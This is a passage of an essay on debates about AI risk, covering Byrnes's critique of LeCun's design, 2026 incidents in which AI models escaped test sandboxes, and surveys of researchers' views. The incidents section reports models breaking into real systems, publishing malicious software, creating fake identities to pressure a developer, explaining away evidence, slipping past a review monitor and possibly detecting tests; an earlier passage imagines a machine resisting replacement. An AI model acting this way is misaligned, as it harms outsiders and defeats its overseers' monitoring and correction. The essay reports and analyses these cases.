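Steven Byrnes, a full-time alignment researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the cost module of LeCun's proposed design. LeCun's paper suggested hard-wired costs resembling hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that a machine with a cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. The paper also suggested rewarding the machine for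 praise from people and for joy in those nearby. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine for keeping the drip running. A network trained to score joy and praise might give this scene the highest possible score.

Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would build such a score, and LeCun may have something better in mind, but the difficulty is general. Adversarial examples exist because a search can find inputs that a network misjudges, and a planner that minimizes cost runs the same kind of search against its own guardrails. Byrnes accepts that a solution probably exists, since human brains produce kindness somehow. He thinks researchers should find it before they build the rest of the machine.

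This design is also in some tension with what LeCun said in 2019, when he wanted objectives that people could update quickly. According to the passages Byrnes quotes, the hard-wired costs "must be immutable", so that neither learning nor outside modification can change them and make the machine drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers could still replace the whole machine with a corrected one, but a machine that plans might have a reason to prevent that.

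LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the approach at his own company, AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

### The security tests of 2026

In the Harvard slides, LeCun also proposed solving alignment through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from doing harm outside it. In the summer of 2026, several AI models either escaped their sandboxes or had never been placed in one.

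On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden data. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

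Six weeks later, in September, Anthropic changed its mind. By then it had found a fourth incident and tested the models' behaviour by re-running parts of the first three with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways: they explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no sign that they had a goal beyond the exercise.

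In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that this was false, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

LeCun rejected this kind of interpretation. In a Fortune interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable".

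His reading explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. His reading also explains why the models attacked anything, since they were assigned to attack and their instructions set no limits on where to look.

A leaky sandbox cannot explain why some models behaved much worse than others in the same scenario. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Given the same scenario, Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

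A separate case in Britain fits his reading less well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. According to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026), the models' actions included creating fake identities to press a real developer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore does not extend to this case. The attempts failed, and Willison's *Incident Report* (2026) quotes the institute as saying it knew of no real-world harm. LeCun could reply that connecting a model to the internet with its usual safeguards off was bad engineering, and the institute no longer does so as standard.

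Even where LeCun is right that the agents did what people asked, his point does little to answer Russell, because the coffee robot also does exactly what people asked. Russell worried about a machine that pursues its assigned task by doing harm nobody thought to rule out, and "recklessness" in Anthropic's sense fairly describes that.

The incidents also bear on LeCun's question about brakes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. The decision was understandable, since there was little evidence at the time that the exercises helped and some weak evidence that they made the model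 lazy. But it roughly fits Mallah's prediction about commercial pressure.

LeCun's idea of using machines to police other machines held up fairly well when Anthropic checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another new system, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Bengio, who had doubted such systems in 2019, now leads an organisation building an AI to act as a guardrail for others, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

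Correction also worked, but slowly. Anthropic did not find the earliest of its four incidents, which happened in January, until August, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. It has since fixed test environments and expanded its safety training, and the newer models behave better in its tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or only detect when they are being tested. If they do detect testing, good results in a sandbox are weak evidence of how the same models would behave outside one.

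## Surveys of AI researchers as evidence against the risk

Some sceptics argued that if the people who understood AI best were not worried, nobody else needed to be. Oren Etzioni made this case in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, using a poll of eminent researchers. He was responding to an earlier survey that Bostrom had relied on in *Superintelligence*.

### The survey Bostrom used

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at a pair of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31 per cent) replied. The response rate ranged from 10 per cent in the Greek association to 65 per cent at the general intelligence conferences, and 29 of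 the 100 most cited researchers replied. About two thirds of the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on one of these subjects, so they were probably not typical of the field.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 for the whole sample and 2050 for the most cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to existential catastrophe, the worst of the five, and 13 per cent to a result that was bad on balance. The most cited researchers gave 8 and 13 per cent.

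These figures average the probabilities that respondents gave, so an average of 8 per cent does not mean that 8 per cent of researchers expect a catastrophe. It could come from ten researchers who each put the chance at 8 per cent, or from one who puts it at 80 per cent and nine who rule it out.

Headlines can also distort a result by changing its wording. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36 per cent of the 327 respondents agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Improve the News wrote in the headline of *Survey* that 36 per cent of researchers "fear" one. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 per cent might call it plausible without fearing it.

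### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The fellowship is an honour usually given to people who have contributed to the field for at least ten years. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, reports that the association sent 193 fellows one anonymous question on his behalf in March 2016. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied.

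| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The last two rows add up to 92.5 per cent. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. But Etzioni had asked the fellows only when they thought superintelligence would arrive, so a fellow who expected it to kill everyone in 2060 would have chosen the same answer, "more than 25 years", as one who expected it to cure every disease that year.

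The poll also gave respondents no way to express uncertainty about the date. In the invented example about Ng's Mars comparison, superintelligence had a 20 per cent chance of arriving in year 15 and would otherwise take decades longer. Someone who accepts those figures would best answer "more than 25 years", even though the chance of early arrival is what makes starting work urgent.

Twenty fellows, a quarter of those who replied, answered "never." Their answers are the best support for Etzioni's conclusion, because a machine that nobody builds cannot harm anyone.

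### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered the poll, and Etzioni had cited his answer, "more than 25 years", as evidence that Russell saw no threat. Russell and Dafoe pointed out that Bostrom had asked researchers about the danger, while Etzioni "did not ask anyone at all". More than half of the most cited researchers in Bostrom's survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or more.

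They also argued, correctly, that the two sets of dates were consistent. The most cited researchers had given 2050 as the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not to exist. Superintelligence would come at the same time or later, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. Bostrom had written that the survey's median answers put too little probability on later dates.

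Dafoe and Russell overstated their own case in places. With only 29 replies, "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and the 15 per cent figure they cited included outcomes that were bad but not existential. They also suggested that Etzioni could just as well have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". But those 60 fellows had said when they thought it would happen, which is a weaker claim than saying it was inevitable.

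Etzioni had also complained that people who made gloomy predictions about AI often ignored its potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten the benefits of cheap electricity. The benefits of a power station are a reason to prevent a meltdown. Bostrom had warmly praised the benefits of a controlled superintelligence.

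Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He thought he and his critics agreed that people should avoid personal attacks, that claims about AI risk should be judged by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said his article had offered "unique data", and that on their remaining differences "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that his data did not show whether anyone saw a threat.

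None of the 80 fellows who answered the poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led much larger surveys that do ask about the danger. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, her team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 participants. The 2023 survey, which expanded from two publication venues to six, had 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three rounds.

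| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
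| Share who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The first date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years closer between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Over the same period, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, and the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Alarm about chatbots is therefore a poor explanation of the 2023 results.

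In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Among all respondents, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent gave them at least a 10 per cent chance.

The team also asked each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered the next 100 years, the same period as Ng's calculation of one in ten million. The median answer to it was 5 per cent, half a million times Ng's figure, although the question covered more kinds of disaster than his.

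Sceptics can find support in the same survey. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents also rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power, the trait that matters most to Bostrom's argument, was the only one with a median rating below an even chance.

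In Russell's version of the danger, an advanced AI does exactly what people tell it to do and the result is not what they wanted. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many apparently agreed with Russell about the danger but were closer to Ng about the timing.

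The 70 per cent who wanted more safety research do not settle that question, because the survey defined such research as anything aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, which includes work on present harms such as biased decisions.

Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon", but Grace had not posted them on the AI Impacts blog by mid-April 2026.

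### How the wording changes the answers

The first two rows of the table should contain nearly the same dates, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. Yet in 2023 the answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have pictured different things, and only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

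A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. The team asked some people for the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance that the machines existed, and others for the probability that they would exist by a given year. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two.

Answers to the questions on extinction were more stable, but a median can exaggerate small differences because people favour round numbers. When asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, 47 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more, and the median was 5 per cent. When asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, 51 per cent answered 10 per cent or more, and the median was 10 per cent. A difference of four percentage points in the share giving such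 answers thus doubled the median, the figure most likely to appear in a headline. The narrower question also received the higher median, which is illogical because loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so the difference may be due to chance.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build machines able to outperform people at everything.

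Because of that assumption, a researcher who thinks such machines have a 1 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction if they do, would answer 5 per cent, although their overall estimate of the risk is 0.05 per cent. Dietterich's objection applies to the question behind the 5 per cent in the table, but not to the three separate questions on extinction or disempowerment, which did not include the assumption and had medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

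Asking for a percentage may push answers up. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who told one group of people that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000 and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". That group's answers were almost a million times lower than answers to the usual wording. If AI researchers responded the same way, their 5 per cent would fall close to Ng's figure.

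Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001 per cent, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that nobody seems to have repeated the result. People who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had time to correct an inflated first guess, give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. These are good reasons not to replace 5 per cent with one in twenty million, but there is still little reason to treat the 5 per cent as a measurement.

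### Who answered and who did not

About 85 per cent of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results overstate how worried the field is.

As precautions, the team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent.

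Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called those effects a particular interest, too few to account for the result on their own. Even if all of them were among the 58 per cent who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, 53 per cent of the remaining respondents would still have given at least that much.

Calculations of this kind cannot rule out a difference between those who replied and those who didn't. The last column below shows how the result for the whole group would depend on the answers of those who didn't reply.

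| Share of non-respondents who would give 5% or more | Share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| 58%, the same as respondents | 58% |
| 48% | 49.5% |
| 29%, half as many as respondents | 33% |

In the second row, the median for the whole group is below 5 per cent, so a modest bias would undo the usual summary that the typical researcher sees at least a 5 per cent risk. Even with the much larger bias in the third row, a third of the field would still give 5 per cent or more. Dietterich's refusal shows that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. When Grace's team asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only 12 answered, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research.

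Etzioni's survey had a much higher response rate, 41 per cent, but this did not make up for the question he left out.

### Expertise in building and in forecasting

Even a perfect sample would show only what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

Some of their forecasts can already be checked. In the first version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later, in September 2026. Respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to produce theorems that top journals would publish, but AI systems were doing research mathematics well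 before that. An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of an earlier date, so one very early result would prove little, but two in the same subject suggest that the group misjudged how quickly AI would progress in mathematics.

Researchers who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics do not necessarily underestimate the danger, because they could still be right that engineers will keep control of AI systems.

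Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, have been less worried than AI experts. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38 per cent among the 88 superforecasters and 3 per cent among the AI experts. However, the superforecasters knew less about AI. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and questions that resolve within a year or two are poor practice for one about 2100.

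### Why researchers disagree

Severin Field, then a fellow of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, tried to find out what caused these differences. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Respondents rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many of the statements resemble the arguments of Ng, Etzioni and LeCun.

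| Statement | Share who agreed | Average among academics | Average among safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
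| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Ten years after Bostrom's book, each of the main dismissals had the support of a large minority, but none had a majority. The 42 per cent in the first row and the 77 per cent in the last add up to 119, so at least 19 per cent of respondents agreed both that AGI is too distant to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

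Field sorted the answers into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

The first group also knew less of the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but the detailed results imply that at least 37 per cent knew a little about it.) Someone who hasn't come across the argument that a coffee robot would disable its off switch is poorly placed to reject it.

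Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would be a good start, but scepticism may also cause ignorance, because researchers who think a subject is silly have little reason to read about it. LeCun knew the argument well and rejected it after a long public exchange with Russell. The sample is also small, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers in it came from Field's own fellowship programme, so the averages for that group in particular may not be representative.

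AAAI itself surveyed researchers for its 2025 presidential panel report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is consistent with the 27 per cent in Field's survey and is a more careful version of Ng's claim that he saw no realistic path. Like Etzioni's poll, it concerns how and when AGI might arrive, not what would happen afterwards. A researcher who doubts that scaling is enough might still expect the missing ideas to appear next year.

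### Whether there is a consensus

Later surveys contradict the claim about experts in Etzioni's article. Whenever researchers could assign their own probability to disaster, many chose one that few people would accept for a bridge or an aircraft.

The surveys also show no consensus that disaster is likely. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2 per cent probability. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, 64 per cent disagreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Of 216 computer science professors questioned in 2023, 72 per cent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. The results vary with the wording and with who was asked, but in each survey most researchers thought a good or tolerable future more likely than a terrible one.

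In 2025, a team at University College London reached a conclusion similar to Etzioni's. It had asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

An open question does not prompt people to think of extinction, but it reveals only which worry comes first. A person can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still name disinformation, which is already happening. Of the eleven scenarios that Grace's respondents rated in 2023, the spread of false information drew the most concern. 86 per cent called it a substantial or extreme concern, and many of the same people gave extinction a chance of 5 per cent or more. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4 per cent, according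 to Grace. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that it took place in the summer of 2024, before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

Opinion may have moved since then. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly, the process I. J. Good described in 1965, but the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Two years earlier, the median respondent in Grace's survey had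 given the argument for such an explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Researchers' views on what to do may have changed too. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 per cent said faster progress would. About 70 per cent of those in the 2025 AAAI survey opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the result. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The three surveys used different questions and different respondents, so they cannot establish how far opinion has shifted.

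## The argument that the warnings came from outsiders

Some sceptics pointed to who was giving the warnings. Hawking was a physicist, Musk and Gates had made their names running technology companies, and Bostrom was a philosopher. None of them built AI systems, and many of the people who did were not worried.

### The claim in 2015

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) argued at length that the warnings came from outsiders, days after Gates's comments on Reddit. The magazine questioned several people who worked on machine learning, including LeCun and Bengio, and said it had chosen them for their experience rather than their published opinions. It concluded that "genuine" researchers, the "people who grapple with making systems that work at all", did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise. Musk had said he invested in a startup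 called Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, and had written that the leading companies were taking great steps to ensure safety. When Popular Science asked Vicarious what it was doing about superintelligence, the company said it was doing nothing.

Ng drew the same contrast a month later, when he told Splinter that "those of us shipping AI technology" saw no realistic path to software that turned evil. The interviewer added that Musk and Hawking were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies", but also mentioned that Demis Hassabis, who was also building AI, was less optimistic, and that Ng had not really answered a question about whether sentient AI might exist in 40 years.

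In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a technologist who had worked at Microsoft, wrote *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* for the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Naam acknowledged that he was not an AI researcher, though he had managed some. He noted that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers either and quoted four people who were: Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. LeCun said that most people who asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards were "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". That may have been true, but it does not answer their question.

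In July 2017 Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation, and Rodney Brooks replied at an event at MIT that people who gave such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he also gave a reason why that experience might matter, saying "we know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". In an interview quoted in the forum thread *FSD very far away due to regulations?*, he said that outsiders, including Musk, were mistaking performance for competence, as he had argued in 2015.

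The argument was still common a year later. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank, wrote that Musk's expertise was in engineering and that computer scientists who built AI had "a completely different view". In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) referred to warnings from prominent people, "none of whom are actual AI experts".

This argument was never quite accurate. Russell co-wrote Hawking's 2014 article, and AI researchers made up most of the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference.

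### Alexander's counter-list

Scott Alexander answered Naam the same month with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that articles on the subject kept quoting the same few sceptics and never mentioned that other researchers disagreed. He listed only full professors at good universities who had many highly cited papers, or very well respected scientists in industry. Each had to work on AI and machine learning and have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity (the point at which machines begin improving themselves beyond human control), extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

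Ten living researchers qualified. Besides Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg, they included Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, and David McAllester, whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. Sutton had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". McAllester thought that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it was prudent to think about safety. He also expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a good opportunity for testing.

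The criteria allowed a researcher to qualify by expecting superintelligence soon, even without fearing it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050, looked forward to intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. The list is therefore much better evidence that serious researchers expected superintelligence than that they expected a disaster. It also could not show how common either view was, because Alexander had looked for people who held those views. Naam's list of four had the same defect.

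Alexander also listed Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines could think, people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". He was partly teasing intellectuals who feared for their jobs, and he took the idea from Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article, points out that Turing thought such machines were a "remote" prospect that would probably arrive within the next millennium, if at all.

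The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Alexander left out, was more plainly worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If the rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Alexander noted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, as someone to look into. In their textbook, Russell and Norvig credit Minsky with a similar example, in which a program built to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

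These early warnings are weak evidence against Brooks, because Turing, Wiener and Good had no experience of getting an AI product to work, and hardly anyone at the time did.

Alexander found that the two camps barely disagreed. The sceptics he read repeatedly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Horvitz had told an interviewer that even a small chance of such scenarios made them worth time and effort. As Alexander described it, both camps thought that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic, but the sceptics put more emphasis on the second point.

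This was a fair description of LeCun and Horvitz in 2015, but not of Ng, who called the fear a phantom and said people were already wasting money on it. Alexander also acknowledged a serious disagreement over how suddenly AI might improve. If progress was slow enough, people could deal with the problem when it arose. He thought most researchers with opinions had not understood the possibility that AI would improve too quickly for anyone to catch up.

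### What practitioners knew

Experience was an advantage on some questions. People who trained image networks knew how easily the networks failed, while an outsider who saw only the demonstrations could overestimate them. In March 2017 a commenter on Econlib, an economics blog, compared the AI warnings to the fear that software would fail in the year 2000. The commenter wrote that computer experts in general had been alarmed, but programmers who worked on code that used dates mostly were not, because they knew that such code rarely compared two-digit years.

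The commenter gave no evidence for this account. If it is right, the programmers could judge the danger because the code already existed and they could read it. AI researchers in 2015 were in a similar position when asked whether current systems would turn on people, and they answered correctly. But they had no system to examine when asked about a superintelligence.

Practitioners with similar experience made very different long-range forecasts. Ng put dangerous AI hundreds or thousands of years away. Legg, in an interview that Alexander quoted, expected an AI boom around 2020, a decade of rapid progress, and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". By December 2026 Legg's forecast looked far better than Ng's. This does not prove that Legg had a reliable method, because it is easy to find one accurate forecaster afterwards. But both men built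 AI, so that experience could not have helped anyone in 2015 choose between their forecasts.

Even the inventor of a technology can misjudge what others will build. Scott Sumner, the economist who wrote the Econlib post, gave the example of David Deutsch, the physicist who came up with the idea of quantum computers in 1985. Deutsch said he had "totally assumed" that nobody would ever manipulate a single atom in the subtle ways such a machine might need, until he saw colleagues doing it in the basement of an Oxford laboratory.

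Practical knowledge is more relevant to how an advanced system would behave, because that depends partly on what training does to a network. LeCun drew on this knowledge when he pointed out that a trained system does not refer to its objective, and a philosopher might well have missed that. But once a practitioner has given the reason, others can check it without knowing who gave it, so the job title adds little.

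### Insiders begin to warn

The claim that only outsiders were worried became untenable on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig (Center for AI Safety, 2023, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to explain adversarial examples, also signed. No leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

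Bengio was one of the "genuine" researchers in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), where he worried that "crazy people" who believed the claims of extreme danger might attack researchers like him.

The statement was very short and did not commit its signatories to a probability or a date, but it does refute the claim that people who build AI do not take extinction seriously. Some critics already had another explanation for the executives' concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that for someone in Sam Altman's position at OpenAI, "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy. Others suspected the companies of wanting to influence the rules.

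These suspicions returned in September 2026, when a much more junior insider warned about AI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

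Two colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

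By then the mild consensus that Alexander had found in 2015 was gone. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

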